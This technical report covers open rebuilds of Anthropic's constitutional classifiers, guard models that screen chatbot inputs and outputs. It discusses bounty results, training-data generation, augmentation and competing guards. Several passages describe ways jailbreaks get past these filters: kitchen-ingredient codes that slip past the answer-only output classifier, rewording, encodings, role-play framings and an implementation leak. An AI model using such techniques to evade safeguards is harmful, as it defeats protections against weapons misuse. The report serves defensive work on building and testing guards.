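# Open rebuilds of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

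## What Anthropic published and what counts as a rebuild

A guard classifier is a model that reads the input or output of another model, called the guarded model, and judges whether the text is harmful enough to block. The guarded model is usually a large language model, like those behind chatbots. Companies train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded or arranged so that the model answers anyway. A guard classifier adds a second check that can still block harmful text when this training fails.

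In January 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a set of guard classifiers that it called constitutional classifiers. The constitution here is a written list of harmful and harmless content categories, not the document of the same name that shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude. A language model uses the list to generate many example prompts and answers, and the classifiers learn from those. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers held up well against determined attackers. Anthropic did not release the weights, training data or code, so anyone who wants the same protection around an open model, one whose weights are free to download, has to work from the description.

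A guard classifier gives each text a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. If a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, its true-positive rate is 95% and its false-positive rate is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Because nearly all chatbot traffic is harmless, even a 0.5% false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, this classifier would block about fifty harmless requests for every harmful one.

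Two kinds of language model matter for building these classifiers. A base model has been pretrained on a large body of text but not trained as an assistant. A helpful-only model has been trained to be useful but not to refuse, so it will answer a dangerous question like any other. Anthropic used helpful-only models to write the harmful training examples. Graders also compared what an attacker extracted with what a helpful-only model would have given.

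Anthropic cared most about the universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific harmful answers. They define it this way because they have in mind a non-expert attempting a long technical process, who needs help at most steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person.

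### One request through the 2025 system

The input classifier checks a user's message before the guarded model answers. Anthropic made it by fine-tuning a Claude model, which means training it further on one narrow task. A fixed template wraps the conversation and ends in an unfinished sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful, and the classifier predicts how that sentence continues. If the harmful ending scores above the threshold, the system blocks the request. A student's question about why it is dangerous to mix bleach with ammonia should pass, because the harmless side of the constitution includes the safe handling of everyday chemicals.

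The guarded model then writes an answer, unless the model itself refuses. As the answer streams to the user, the output classifier estimates at each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the stream.

The output classifier reads only the answer, so an attacker can disguise a harmful answer as a recipe by telling the model to call each dangerous reagent by the name of a kitchen ingredient. Anthropic addressed this by training the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code or cipher, whatever its purpose. A rebuild that copies only the output classifier therefore has a known vulnerability.

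Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer adds by replaying a random tenth of the prompts from their human attack programme. About 16% of them succeeded against a helpful-only model. That figure is low for a model with no safeguards, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until they no longer asked for anything harmful. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14%. Adding an input classifier accounted for most of the drop on this sample, lowering the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

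The code around the classifiers matters too. One participant in the programme seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the success to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

### Two versions, two sets of numbers

The 2025 paper describes a prototype, which people attacked, and a later version for chemical weapons, which Anthropic tested automatically. Neither system achieved all the results that people often quote together: thousands of hours of attack, 95% of jailbreaks stopped, and hardly any extra refusals.

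| | Prototype | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution covers | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | chemical weapons only |
| Classifiers start from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Guarded model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| Attack | 183 active participants, over 3,000 estimated hours | automated jailbreak attempts on ten questions |
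| Result | no report answered all ten questions at half an unguarded model's detail | over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals | about 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra inference cost | high | 23.7% |

For the prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through the security company HackerOne and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The figure of "over 3,000 hours" for the time participants spent is a cautious estimate from the logs. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, but its calibration relies on self-reported hours, which may be too high. Participants submitted 113 jailbreak reports. Nine of these answered more than six of the ten questions at half the detail of a helpful-only model, and none answered more than five at full detail. The best attacks mostly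 exploited the grading, either by rewording questions to make them innocuous or by producing answers so long that they gained points from length alone.

The prototype's resistance to 3,000 hours of attack is good evidence that it was robust. But it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot, which is too much for a commercial product. The result therefore provides little evidence about how a usable filter would fare.

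The chemical-weapons version is the usable one, but the evidence for its robustness is weaker because no human attackers tested it in the paper. Anthropic instead generated attacks by combining known jailbreak techniques. The accompanying blog post, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 10,000 attacks and a 4.4% success rate. The paper calls the attacks held-out, meaning that the classifiers had not trained on them, but it also says that some of the text changes in the full test set overlapped with those in training. A separate subset of 5,681 attempts used only techniques absent from the training data. The success rate is not directly comparable with the bounty's, because the two tests also defined a successful attack differently. An answer to an automated attack counted as harmful if it covered a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only answer and at least two distinct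 harmful ones, whereas the bounty required half the helpful-only score.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The figure also applies to a narrow constitution. When Anthropic used the same improved method with the prototype's broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, beyond those the guarded model refused by itself.

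The 23.7% is an estimate from API prices. Inputs in the underlying sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so the input classifier processes nearly all the extra tokens. An operator with shorter prompts would get a different number.

Anthropic invited human attackers again in February 2025, with a week-long public demo in which anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people tried, spending about 3,700 hours in total. Four got it to answer all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic judged borderline. Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak in a "bug bounty program", which is easy to confuse with the bounty in the paper, in which no one found a universal jailbreak.

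In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later tested a system of the same type as the 2025 design, with an input classifier and an answer-only output classifier. They set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Across 695,000 attack queries, red teamers (people whom a developer invites to attack its system) found 13 serious vulnerabilities. With four of the jailbreaks, they got answers to all eight target questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The attackers reported that these took 27 hours of work on average. Universal jailbreaks, which the bounty had failed to produce, therefore did exist for this type of system, at least when the filter was lenient enough for real use.

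Anthropic responded with a new design, which replaces the pair with a classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. A probe on the guarded model's internal states, which uses very little compute, screens traffic first. The new system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because the 0.38 was an increase over an unguarded model in a small sample. In their table comparing the systems, Cunningham and colleagues list the older design at 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The fall in serious vulnerabilities per thousand attack queries, from 0.019 to 0.005, is more impressive.

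### What came out and what stayed in

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution of the chemical-weapons version in an appendix, including both the harmful categories and a much longer list of harmless ones. They also published the exact wording of the template around the input classifier's text, the output classifier's loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), and the schedule by which that function changes during training. The paper gives the limits on false positives that Anthropic used when it chose thresholds, and it describes how language models graded the attacks. It also reports several experiments that remove or swap one part of the method at a time. For example, classifiers did better when they started from a base model than from a finished assistant, and robustness dropped sharply without the harmless half of the constitution.

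Anthropic released no classifier weights, training examples or training code, so readers have nothing to run. It published the chemical-weapons constitution but not the one behind the prototype, which people spent thousands of hours attacking. The scaling experiments show that more training data helps, but they give amounts only in relative terms, so a reader can't tell how much Anthropic used. Even with complete instructions, an outsider would need substitutes for the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the helpful-only Claude that wrote the training examples, and the benign text that Anthropic collected from contractors, none of which were ever available to outsiders.

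Anthropic has given three answers on whether the instructions were complete. In a footnote at the start of the method section, it says the paper will "omit certain details to preserve system security". Appendix A.5 of the same paper lists easily missed implementation tips "to help reproduce our results". In the blog post, Anthropic says the paper "contains all the details" of the method and the classifiers.

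The blog post is wrong if the footnote is right. The footnote is consistent with the appendix, because the tips there are general and none would help an attacker much. The tips are to filter refusals and off-topic answers out of the synthetic data, check that generated attacks draw harmful answers from a helpful-only model, include real-world traffic in the test set, and keep revising the constitution as weaknesses appear. Sharma and colleagues add that they did not confirm all of these tips in controlled experiments. The omissions plausibly concern things an attacker could use, such as the exact list of text transformations in the training data, since an attacker could start by trying transformations that aren't on it. But the paper doesn't specify what was left out, so someone who rebuilds the system and gets worse results cannot tell whether the cause is a withheld detail, a weaker base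 model or a mistake of their own.

### Three grades of open work

In this report, a rebuild is an open system whose makers set out to recreate some or all of Anthropic's published design. The definition depends on intent because many open guard models do a similar job without copying that design.

The top grade is a rebuild of the whole method. It would start from a written constitution, generate harmful and harmless examples from it, vary them and mix in benign text, train a classifier for the input and a streaming one for the output, and set thresholds using ordinary traffic. Then it would put both classifiers around a model and have people search for universal jailbreaks. This last step is easy to omit but should be kept, because resistance to universal jailbreaks is the claim that made the original worth copying. The second grade is a rebuild of one part, such as the constitution-driven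 data or the arrangement of filters. The third grade is an independent design for the same problem, which serves only as a comparison.

A brief search of arXiv and the general web on 4 December 2026 found no public project that has rebuilt the whole recipe by this standard. The search did not cover Hugging Face or LessWrong, where a small project could easily have been posted, so it is only weak evidence that none exists.

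Two models from Astroware AI come nearest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an input classifier with open weights and claims to be the first open-weights implementation of Anthropic's approach. It follows Anthropic in using a constitution to generate training data and in emphasizing harmless examples, but it covers far more subjects, with 46 policies on everything from chemical weapons to copyright, divided into 2,940 subcategories. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) adds an output classifier that applies the same constitution to answers and scores them token by token. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, it also reads the prompt, and its training labels mark where in an answer the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues consider it closest to Anthropic's work in its approach to data and closest to another open model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, in form.

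Each of the two rebuilds one part, and together they cover most of the recipe. They fall short mainly on testing. Astroware describes a weekly programme of attacks on the two guards in combination, but the headline results of both reports are scores on collections of labelled prompts and answers. Those scores are weak evidence of whether a patient attacker can find one strategy that gets past the guards across a whole domain. The output classifier's scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lenin and colleagues built its second round of training data partly from an earlier version's mistakes on the same six benchmarks they report, although they screened out copies of the test items. Both reports are a company's account of its own product.

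FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, rebuilt a different part. Its pipeline uses open models, with one prompted classifier before the guarded model and another after it.

The remaining systems are independent designs. Llama Guard, the oldest of the widely used ones, sorts prompts and answers by a fixed list of risks. WildGuard also detects whether an answer is a refusal, ShieldGemma applies the approach to Google's Gemma models, NemoGuard uses a taxonomy meant for businesses, and PolyGuard covers 17 languages. OmniGuard generates reasoning before it assigns a label. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Nemotron-3.5-Safety and Shieldstral also use written rules, but the operator supplies these to a finished classifier at the time of use, whereas Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data. Lenin and colleagues point out that all of these systems judge an answer only once it is complete. Qwen3Guard-Stream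 is the independent design closest to Anthropic's output classifier because it scores every token as it arrives.

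## Turning a constitution into labelled examples

Anthropic's classifiers are trained on examples generated from the constitution, so they do not use the constitution itself when they classify a message. To block something new, an operator can edit the constitution, which is a list in plain English, and generate new training data without asking people to collect and label real messages. However, the classifier also learns any mismatch between the constitution and the generated examples.

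### The two lists

The chemical-weapons constitution that Sharma and colleagues published consists of a harmful list and a harmless list. The harmful list is short, using the schedules of an international treaty to identify the chemicals and then naming the activities that count as harmful when they involve those chemicals. The harmless list has more than a hundred entries, most only a few words long, grouped into harmless chemistry, harmful non-chemistry and harmless non-chemistry.

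Harmless chemistry includes cooking, cleaning products and school laboratory work. It also includes very basic or vague information about chemical weapons, so a pupil who asks what they are should get an answer. Harmless non-chemistry includes topics such as gardening advice and making a sandwich.

The constitution's harmless list includes a category for harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam or counterfeiting money. They are on that list because this classifier is meant to block only harmful chemistry requests, and the guarded model's own training or another filter has to handle the rest. A classifier trained on an unchanged copy of the constitution will therefore learn to let ransomware requests through.

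Some of the harmless entries reuse wording from the harmful list in an innocent setting, such as scaling up agricultural production, increasing one's concentration at work and ordering a product on Amazon. They are presumably there to keep the classifier from treating a word like "concentration" as a sign of danger.

### From a category to a labelled example

Sharma and colleagues describe the generation step in three sentences. A helpful-only model writes queries that span the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each query. A prompted language model then removes any refusals from the queries and answers.

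For the first of these steps, the paper refers readers to a post about how Anthropic trained Claude's character. Willison (2024) quotes the relevant passage in *8th June 2024*, an entry on his link blog. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to "generate a variety of human messages that are relevant to a character trait". To make classifier data, one would replace the trait with a category.

An appendix describes a supplementary set of harmless conversations about dangerous topics. To produce it, a language model expanded a list into topics and subtopics, then wrote single-turn and multi-turn conversations about them. Sharma and colleagues call this process similar to the main pipeline, so the main pipeline probably used topics and subtopics too.

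Nobody needs to read the examples to label them. If the instruction asked for a query from the harmful list, the query is presumably labelled harmful, and the same goes for answers. The label is right only if the generator followed the instruction, and even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic. Storing these responses as harmful answers trains the output classifier to flag polite refusals and unrelated text.

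*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a Swahili refusal passed an English keyword filter and entered the training data as a harmless prompt. Its developers found the refusal while translating the data, and replaced the filter with one that compares meanings. The new filter turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the text's similarity to sixteen stock refusals. Refusals in other languages scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so the filter drops anything above 0.72.

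A harmless rule is enough to show the whole process. Suppose a school runs a tutoring chatbot that must not write essays for students to hand in for a grade. Someone writes a constitution with the same structure as Anthropic's, and a language model generates messages from it:

| Part of the constitution | Generated message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: writing work that a student will submit for a grade | "My essay on the causes of the First World War is due tomorrow. Write it so it sounds like me." | harmful |
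| Harmless: help with essays | "My essay on the causes of the First World War is due tomorrow. Which of my paragraphs is weakest?" | harmless |
| Harmless: misconduct unrelated to essays | "How do I log in as my teacher and change my mark?" | harmless |
| Harmless: everything else | "How do I grade a gravel drive so the rain runs off?" | harmless |

The two essay messages are a useful pair because they share a subject, a deadline and most of their words, so a classifier can separate them only by what the student wants. The message about the teacher's account is labelled harmless because it falls outside what this classifier is meant to detect.

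The generator then writes two answers to the essay request. The harmful answer is the finished essay, and the harmless one might be an outline with questions for the student to work through. Both go into the output classifier's training data, labelled harmful and harmless. If the generator refuses when instructed to write the finished essay, the filter deletes its reply.

This example also shows a weakness in judging answers alone. The same finished essay on the First World War would break the rule if a student asked for it but not if a magazine editor did. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asked for them, so an answer-only classifier suits Anthropic's subject better than the school's.

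The school's project is also easier than Anthropic's because ordinary commercial chatbots will usually write the essay. A project needs a helpful-only model when its constitution forbids things that ordinary models refuse to write.

### Why harmless examples raise the catch rate

Sharma and colleagues tested what the harmless list contributes by training classifiers without the data generated from it. The training data still included plenty of harmless text from a fixed pool of ordinary benign material. Adding the harmless-list data improved robustness by over 40%.

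Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests because the comparison holds the false-positive rate fixed. An operator first decides how many false alarms are acceptable, and that decision limits how low the threshold can go.

Suppose an operator has 1,000 harmless messages, including 20 about chemistry homework, and will accept five false alarms. A classifier that has never seen harmless chemistry might give the homework scores between 0.80 and 0.95 and the other harmless messages low scores. To keep the false alarms down to five, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.9. If 100 harmful messages then arrive, the classifier might catch only the fifty blunt ones, which score over 0.95. It would miss forty disguised messages that score between 0.65 and 0.9, and ten that are so well disguised that they score almost nothing.

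After training on harmless chemistry, the same classifier might score the homework at 0.3. The operator can then lower the threshold to 0.6 without extra false alarms, and the classifier now catches ninety harmful messages, even though their scores have not changed. Sharma and colleagues explain their result in much the same way. They say the harmless data probably helps the classifier recognise the harmless queries that they use to set thresholds.

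In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed one bucket at a time. Performance fell whichever bucket they left out, including those covering unrelated crimes and sandwich-making. The drop was larger for the output classifier, and no single bucket mattered most for both classifiers. But leaving out a bucket also makes the training set smaller, and they do not mention replacing the missing examples. Part of the drop in either experiment may come from having less data.

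In preliminary experiments, Anthropic's researchers looked for subjects that a trained classifier refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained, which reduced false positives. Someone rebuilding the classifiers could use the same procedure without Anthropic's data, provided they had realistic harmless traffic to test on.

Anthropic's two systems are weaker evidence for the same point. The later version refused far less traffic than the prototype. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues list "explicitly including a harmless constitution" among the improvements, but the main text says they expanded an existing one. Either way, they also changed the subject, the training settings and the amount of data, so the drop in refusals cannot be attributed to the harmless list alone.

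It is less clear how similar harmless examples should be to harmful ones. Anthropic left automatically generated attacks out of the chemical-weapons version because the accompanying "benign" examples were too similar to the harmful categories, which made the training data noisier. *HaloGuard 1.0* deliberately makes the two similar. For each harmful subcategory, its pipeline generates a harmless twin that keeps the topic and as much of the vocabulary as possible and changes only the purpose. The twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, law or clinical practice, and refers to real statutes, cases or incidents. A search-backed check during development found that about 3% of these references were wrong.

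Both teams could be right. A close pair helps if its labels are correct, but a "harmless" twin that contains working instructions teaches the guard to allow them. The HaloGuard pipeline checks for such twins and rejects or rewrites them. But Astroware reports no experiment that leaves out the pairs, so the case for them rests on the argument and on the complete system's benchmark scores.

### What outsiders have to guess

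Anthropic did not publish the prompts that turned a category into queries and answers, or the broader constitution behind the prototype. It also did not disclose the number of examples it generated for each category, the ratio of harmful to harmless examples, or the sampling settings, which control how varied a model's text is.

One published prompt comes fairly close to the missing ones. Anthropic used it to build the rubrics for grading attacks. It contains the harmful list almost word for word, followed by a much shorter list of harmless topics and instructions for using both. A rebuild could adapt that layout to generate examples, but the team would still have to guess the wording. The wording largely determines what the examples look like, so two teams could start from the same constitution and end up with quite different classifiers.

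*HaloGuard 1.0* provides a starting point for the ratio. Its data is 35% harmful prompts, 48% harmless prompts close to a policy boundary, and 17% broadly harmless prompts. The English-only version aims for 30%, 40% and 30%. Astroware adjusted the mixture after an early multilingual build in which translated harmless prompts grew to about 66% of the pool and the guard caught fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. HaloGuard covers 46 policies, so a classifier for one narrow subject may need a different balance.

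The sampling settings matter because language models repeat themselves. A model asked for 500 questions from one category will produce many that are the same question in slightly different words. *BARRED* (2026), which describes another method for training guards on custom policies, calls this problem mode collapse, in which a model's outputs cluster around typical responses.

One remedy is to divide the categories more finely. HaloGuard's pipeline takes a narrow subcategory and varies how the user asks, how much detail they want and what format they want it in. The team also found that generated prompts have better grammar and more explicit wording than real messages, so they have the generator imitate the length and tone of a message from an existing collection. The harmful prompt and its twin share this style, so the classifier cannot use it to guess the label.

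### Substitutes for the helpful-only model

The biggest obstacle is that outsiders lack a suitable model to write the harmful examples. Anthropic has a version of Claude that will answer dangerous questions and has the knowledge to answer them well. This mainly affects projects that train a classifier. FAR.AI's pipeline does not need a training set because it prompts existing models to act as classifiers.

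*Open models with their refusals removed.* People publish altered versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse, which seem the obvious replacement. One search found no guard training data made with such models, which is weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Even if the model never refused, its data would probably differ from Anthropic's. Removing refusals does not add knowledge, so a weaker model would give vaguer and less accurate answers, and a classifier trained on them might not recognise an expert answer. Anyone using this approach would also have to store a large file of dangerous instructions safely.

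Existing collections of harmful prompts require no generator and contain some messages from real users. HaloGuard's pool of style examples draws on several, including WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat. Their labels are a problem because each collection reflects its creators' idea of what counts as harmful. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent mistakes on English benchmarks and blamed the benchmark's label for 51% of them. Among prompts labelled harmful that the guard classified as safe, it blamed the label for 77%, including a request for a joke about men.

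Those percentages come from a company evaluating its own product against its own constitution, so they measure disagreement better than error. Disagreement is the relevant problem when building training data, though, because a project that imports the labels along with the prompts trains partly on somebody else's policy. HaloGuard's pipeline takes the wording from these collections and uses the constitution to set the boundary. General collections also probably contain few examples on any one narrow subject, such as chemical weapons.

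Commercial models and ordinary open ones write well, but they have been trained to refuse. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes open-source software for generating data from written policies, warns that a model asked for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own training about what is acceptable and misses the target policy. It adds that naive generation often yields benign examples in place of harmful ones, and that training on these leads to over-refusal. Many models' licences also forbid using their output to train other models.

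HaloGuard's translation step gives some idea of how much data is lost to refusals. The team used four models, some commercial and some open, to translate harmful prompts and their twins into other languages. Refusals typically removed between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in each language, and more in languages with little training text. Models should refuse to translate harmful prompts less often than they refuse to write them, because the harmful text already exists. The report does not name the model that wrote the English originals or say how often it refused.

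The losses are probably concentrated among the most dangerous requests, which a model is most likely to refuse, so the training set becomes thinnest where the guard most needs examples. A model may also weaken a request instead of refusing it, and a refusal filter won't catch that. The HaloGuard team added a second model to reject weakened translations, but in an Amharic pilot it rejected 29 of 30 translations that the team's refusal check and manual review had found accurate. The team turned the second model off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

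Astroware partly blames refusals for HaloGuard's worst multilingual results. The smaller model flags 68.5% of safe prompts in the Indic languages and 62.7% in the Southeast Asian ones. Astroware says these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples and lose the most of them to refusals. The first claim contradicts its own data table, where harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 26.7% of the data for the European and Semitic group, where HaloGuard does best. Refusals may still have hurt in a way these shares don't show, such as by removing the clearest examples.

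A project can also avoid part of the problem by generating only questions. Training an input classifier requires dangerous requests but no dangerous answers, and a model that will not explain how to do something may still write a question asking how. *HaloGuard 1.0* needs only questions. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* generates answers too, but they follow the policy even for prompts designed to break it. That data could help train an input classifier or test a chatbot, but it has no harmful answers for training an output classifier.

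### Other guards trained from written policies

*HaloGuard 1.0* credits Anthropic for its method. Other projects generate guard data from written policies in different ways, and their methods are useful to a rebuild whether or not they derive from Anthropic's.

*Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) uses a similar pipeline. A language model reads a policy and writes prompts that comply with it and prompts that break it, each with a label and a reason for the label. The same model then reviews its labels and corrects the examples it got wrong. This should catch occasional mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the policy, because the model is checking its own work.

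*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a separate verifier model for this check. More unusually, it also keeps the text and changes the rule. A teacher model takes a labelled message and writes new rules that either preserve or reverse the judgement. In the school example, the request for an essay would stay the same, but a new rule permitting essays that nobody will grade might make it acceptable. A guard trained this way has to use the rule, because the message alone no longer determines the label. Anthropic's classifiers don't need this skill because their policy is fixed during training.

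DynaGuard, the best-documented of these projects, reads the operator's policy each time it judges a conversation, as YuFeng-XGuard does. For its training data, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote about 500 rules by hand and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 policies, most with only a few rules. Smaller commercial models then wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot for each policy, including some in which the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule.

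The commercial models' refusals probably mattered little here, because many of the rules concern ordinary business matters, such as whether a chatbot may offer a refund. For traditional safety subjects, DynaGuard used four existing datasets, BeaverTails, WildGuard, ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0, and converted their labels into simple policies. The first stage of training used 40,000 of the generated examples and another 40,000 from the four datasets combined. This is a sensible compromise, but DynaGuard therefore does not show how to generate dangerous examples without a helpful-only model.

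The DynaGuard paper doesn't mention Anthropic's constitutional classifiers in its survey of earlier guard models or its account of the data, so DynaGuard seems to have arrived at policy-driven data independently. *BARRED* argues that guards of this kind are less accurate than ones trained for a single task and need larger models. If that is right, it favours Anthropic's choice to build the policy into the classifier, although the classifier must then be retrained whenever the policy changes. But *BARRED* is promoting its own method for training such single-policy guards, so it is not a neutral source for this comparison.

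A rebuild could still borrow DynaGuard's approach to labels. Hoover and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each conversation against one rule at a time, rather than assume it matched the instruction that produced it. They used single rules because general-purpose models judge them more reliably than long policies. Three people then checked 743 examples, chosen to be harder than average. Their agreement with the automatic labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sharma and colleagues describe no comparable human check in their account of generating the data.

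## Augmentation, benign data and the size of the training set

A language model asked to write a harmful request tends to write a clean, direct one, but attackers rarely write that way. Anthropic therefore altered its generated examples in various ways before training, a step known as augmentation. It also added ordinary harmless text and, for some classifiers, attacks written by a language model. The 2025 paper describes each of these steps but gives almost no quantities.

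### One example in several versions

Augmentation changes how an example is worded or presented but keeps its label. Sharma and colleagues name five kinds: translation, paraphrasing by a language model, variations in the system prompt (the operator's instructions before a conversation), jailbreaking techniques, and combinations of these. They augmented answers as well as requests.

In the school example, one copy of the request for a finished essay on the First World War could be translated into Spanish, and another could be rewritten to ramble and include spelling mistakes. A third could follow a system prompt that introduces the chatbot as a cheerful history tutor, and a fourth could present the essay as a prop for a school play. A fifth could combine the Spanish wording with the play. All five keep the label "harmful", so the classifier trains on six examples instead of one and is less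 likely to rely on the language or the cover story.

The copied label is right only if the augmented prompt keeps the original's meaning. A system prompt that describes the chatbot as a writing assistant for a history magazine would make the essay acceptable and the label wrong. Paraphrasing can also change the meaning. Anthropic checked its test prompts for this by comparing the answer to each altered prompt with the answer to the original, and it dropped any prompt whose answers had too little in common. Sharma and colleagues don't mention doing the same for augmented training data. Developers of a rebuild could run this check on their training data if they had a model that would answer the harmful prompts.

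Anthropic's input classifier is supposed to block attempts to set up a cipher even when the content is harmless, so encoding a harmless request can change its label. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes the opposite policy. Its pipeline encodes both harmful and harmless prompts without changing their labels, so a harmless prompt written in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, still counts as safe. Either policy can work, but a team that combined Anthropic's cipher rule with HaloGuard's augmentation would be training on contradictory labels.

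HaloGuard's pipeline alters both harmful and harmless examples because a classifier will otherwise use the alteration itself to tell them apart. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the resulting classifier associated non-Latin script with danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Anthropic's prototype also trained on augmented examples of both kinds, but Sharma and colleagues don't say whether the two kinds received the same mix of changes.

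Translation can also leave a subtler clue, because language models tend to turn slang and fragments into tidy, formal prose. A classifier might then learn to judge translated prompts by their tone. HaloGuard's pipeline makes the translating model first write down the tone of the original and then keep it in the translation.

Anthropic did not publish its list of transformations, how often it used each one, or the code. The paper's credits mention a library of composable jailbreak transformations used for both training and testing, which probably explains why some transformations appeared in both. An outsider could start from h4rm3l (Doumbouya et al., 2024), a scheme for chaining simple text changes into attacks that Anthropic followed when building its test set.

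To vary HaloGuard's training data, Astroware uses a language model to reframe prompts in more than 60 patterns, such as role-play, claimed authority or a research pretext. Separate code makes mechanical changes, such as encodings, odd spacing, look-alike characters, or wrapping the text in a table. Astroware drew its final data from a pool of about 623,000 plain records, 210,000 with a mechanical change, 74,000 with a reframing and 26,000 with both, and these categories overlap. The mix in the final training set is unknown, because the export dropped the tags that record each example's changes.

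HaloGuard's training data also contains few prompts that combine another language with a cover story, although Anthropic's description allows this combination. The pipeline translates plain prompts and their harmless counterparts but not the reframed versions. Astroware left those untranslated to limit cost and label errors.

Augmentation also makes testing harder. If a prompt is in the training set and its Spanish translation is in the test set, a good score may only mean that the classifier recognised the prompt. The HaloGuard pipeline therefore assigns a prompt, its harmless counterpart and every altered or translated copy to the same side of the split. Any rebuild should do this, but it is easy to overlook because a search for exact duplicates won't find the copies.

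### Attacks written by a language model

Augmentation makes known kinds of change to existing examples, while in automated red teaming a language model writes the attacks. Anthropic gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and a forbidden question from the generated data. The model outlined a conversation in stages and then filled in each stage, which let it produce long, multi-turn attacks. Anthropic ran these against a target system, and other prompted models judged whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks could serve as examples for later attempts.

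Training on every successful attack made the classifiers refuse too much. According to Sharma and colleagues, many of these attacks did not obtain an answer to the original question, so including them added noise to the training data and lowered scores on automated tests. Anthropic therefore sampled a helpful-only model's answer to the original question and kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped with it sufficiently. A team without a helpful-only model has no such model to generate the attacks or to filter them.

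This pipeline produces only harmful examples. To balance them, Anthropic generated a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about dangerous topics, with questions such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and these conversations generally made up less than 2% of the training samples, so the attacks alone were probably about 1% at most.

Sharma and colleagues say this data improved the bug-bounty classifiers, but they give no measurement, so its value is hard to judge. They left it out of the chemical-weapons version because the harmless conversations were too close to harmful ones. The attacks might still have helped if paired with better harmless conversations. The sample questions in the paper look safe enough, so the problem probably came from later turns or more detailed answers.

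Training on automated red-teaming data does not necessarily cause over-refusal. The prototype had a high refusal rate, but the improved classifiers refused far less even though they also trained on this data and used the same CBRN constitution.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still listed automated red teaming as future work that could yield better classifiers. They tested their probes only on exchanges from red teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training. This implies that other red teamers' work had been used, a source of attacks that outsiders don't have.

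Astroware collects attacks from people too. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a weekly competition in which people submit attacks for four days and Astroware spends the other three retraining the guard on the ones that worked. Payment depends on the quality and novelty of the attacks, and a similarity filter removes near-copies. Astroware doesn't report how many attacks it collected or how much the guard improved from one cycle to the next, so the value of this data is also unknown.

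A small team could reasonably leave automated red teaming until last. It requires a model that most outsiders don't have, it supplied very little of Anthropic's data, and no published experiment isolates its benefit.

### The benign pool

The benign pool is ordinary harmless text not generated from the constitution. Anthropic added it to reduce false alarms. It contains answers as well as questions, because the output classifier must also be trained on harmless answers.

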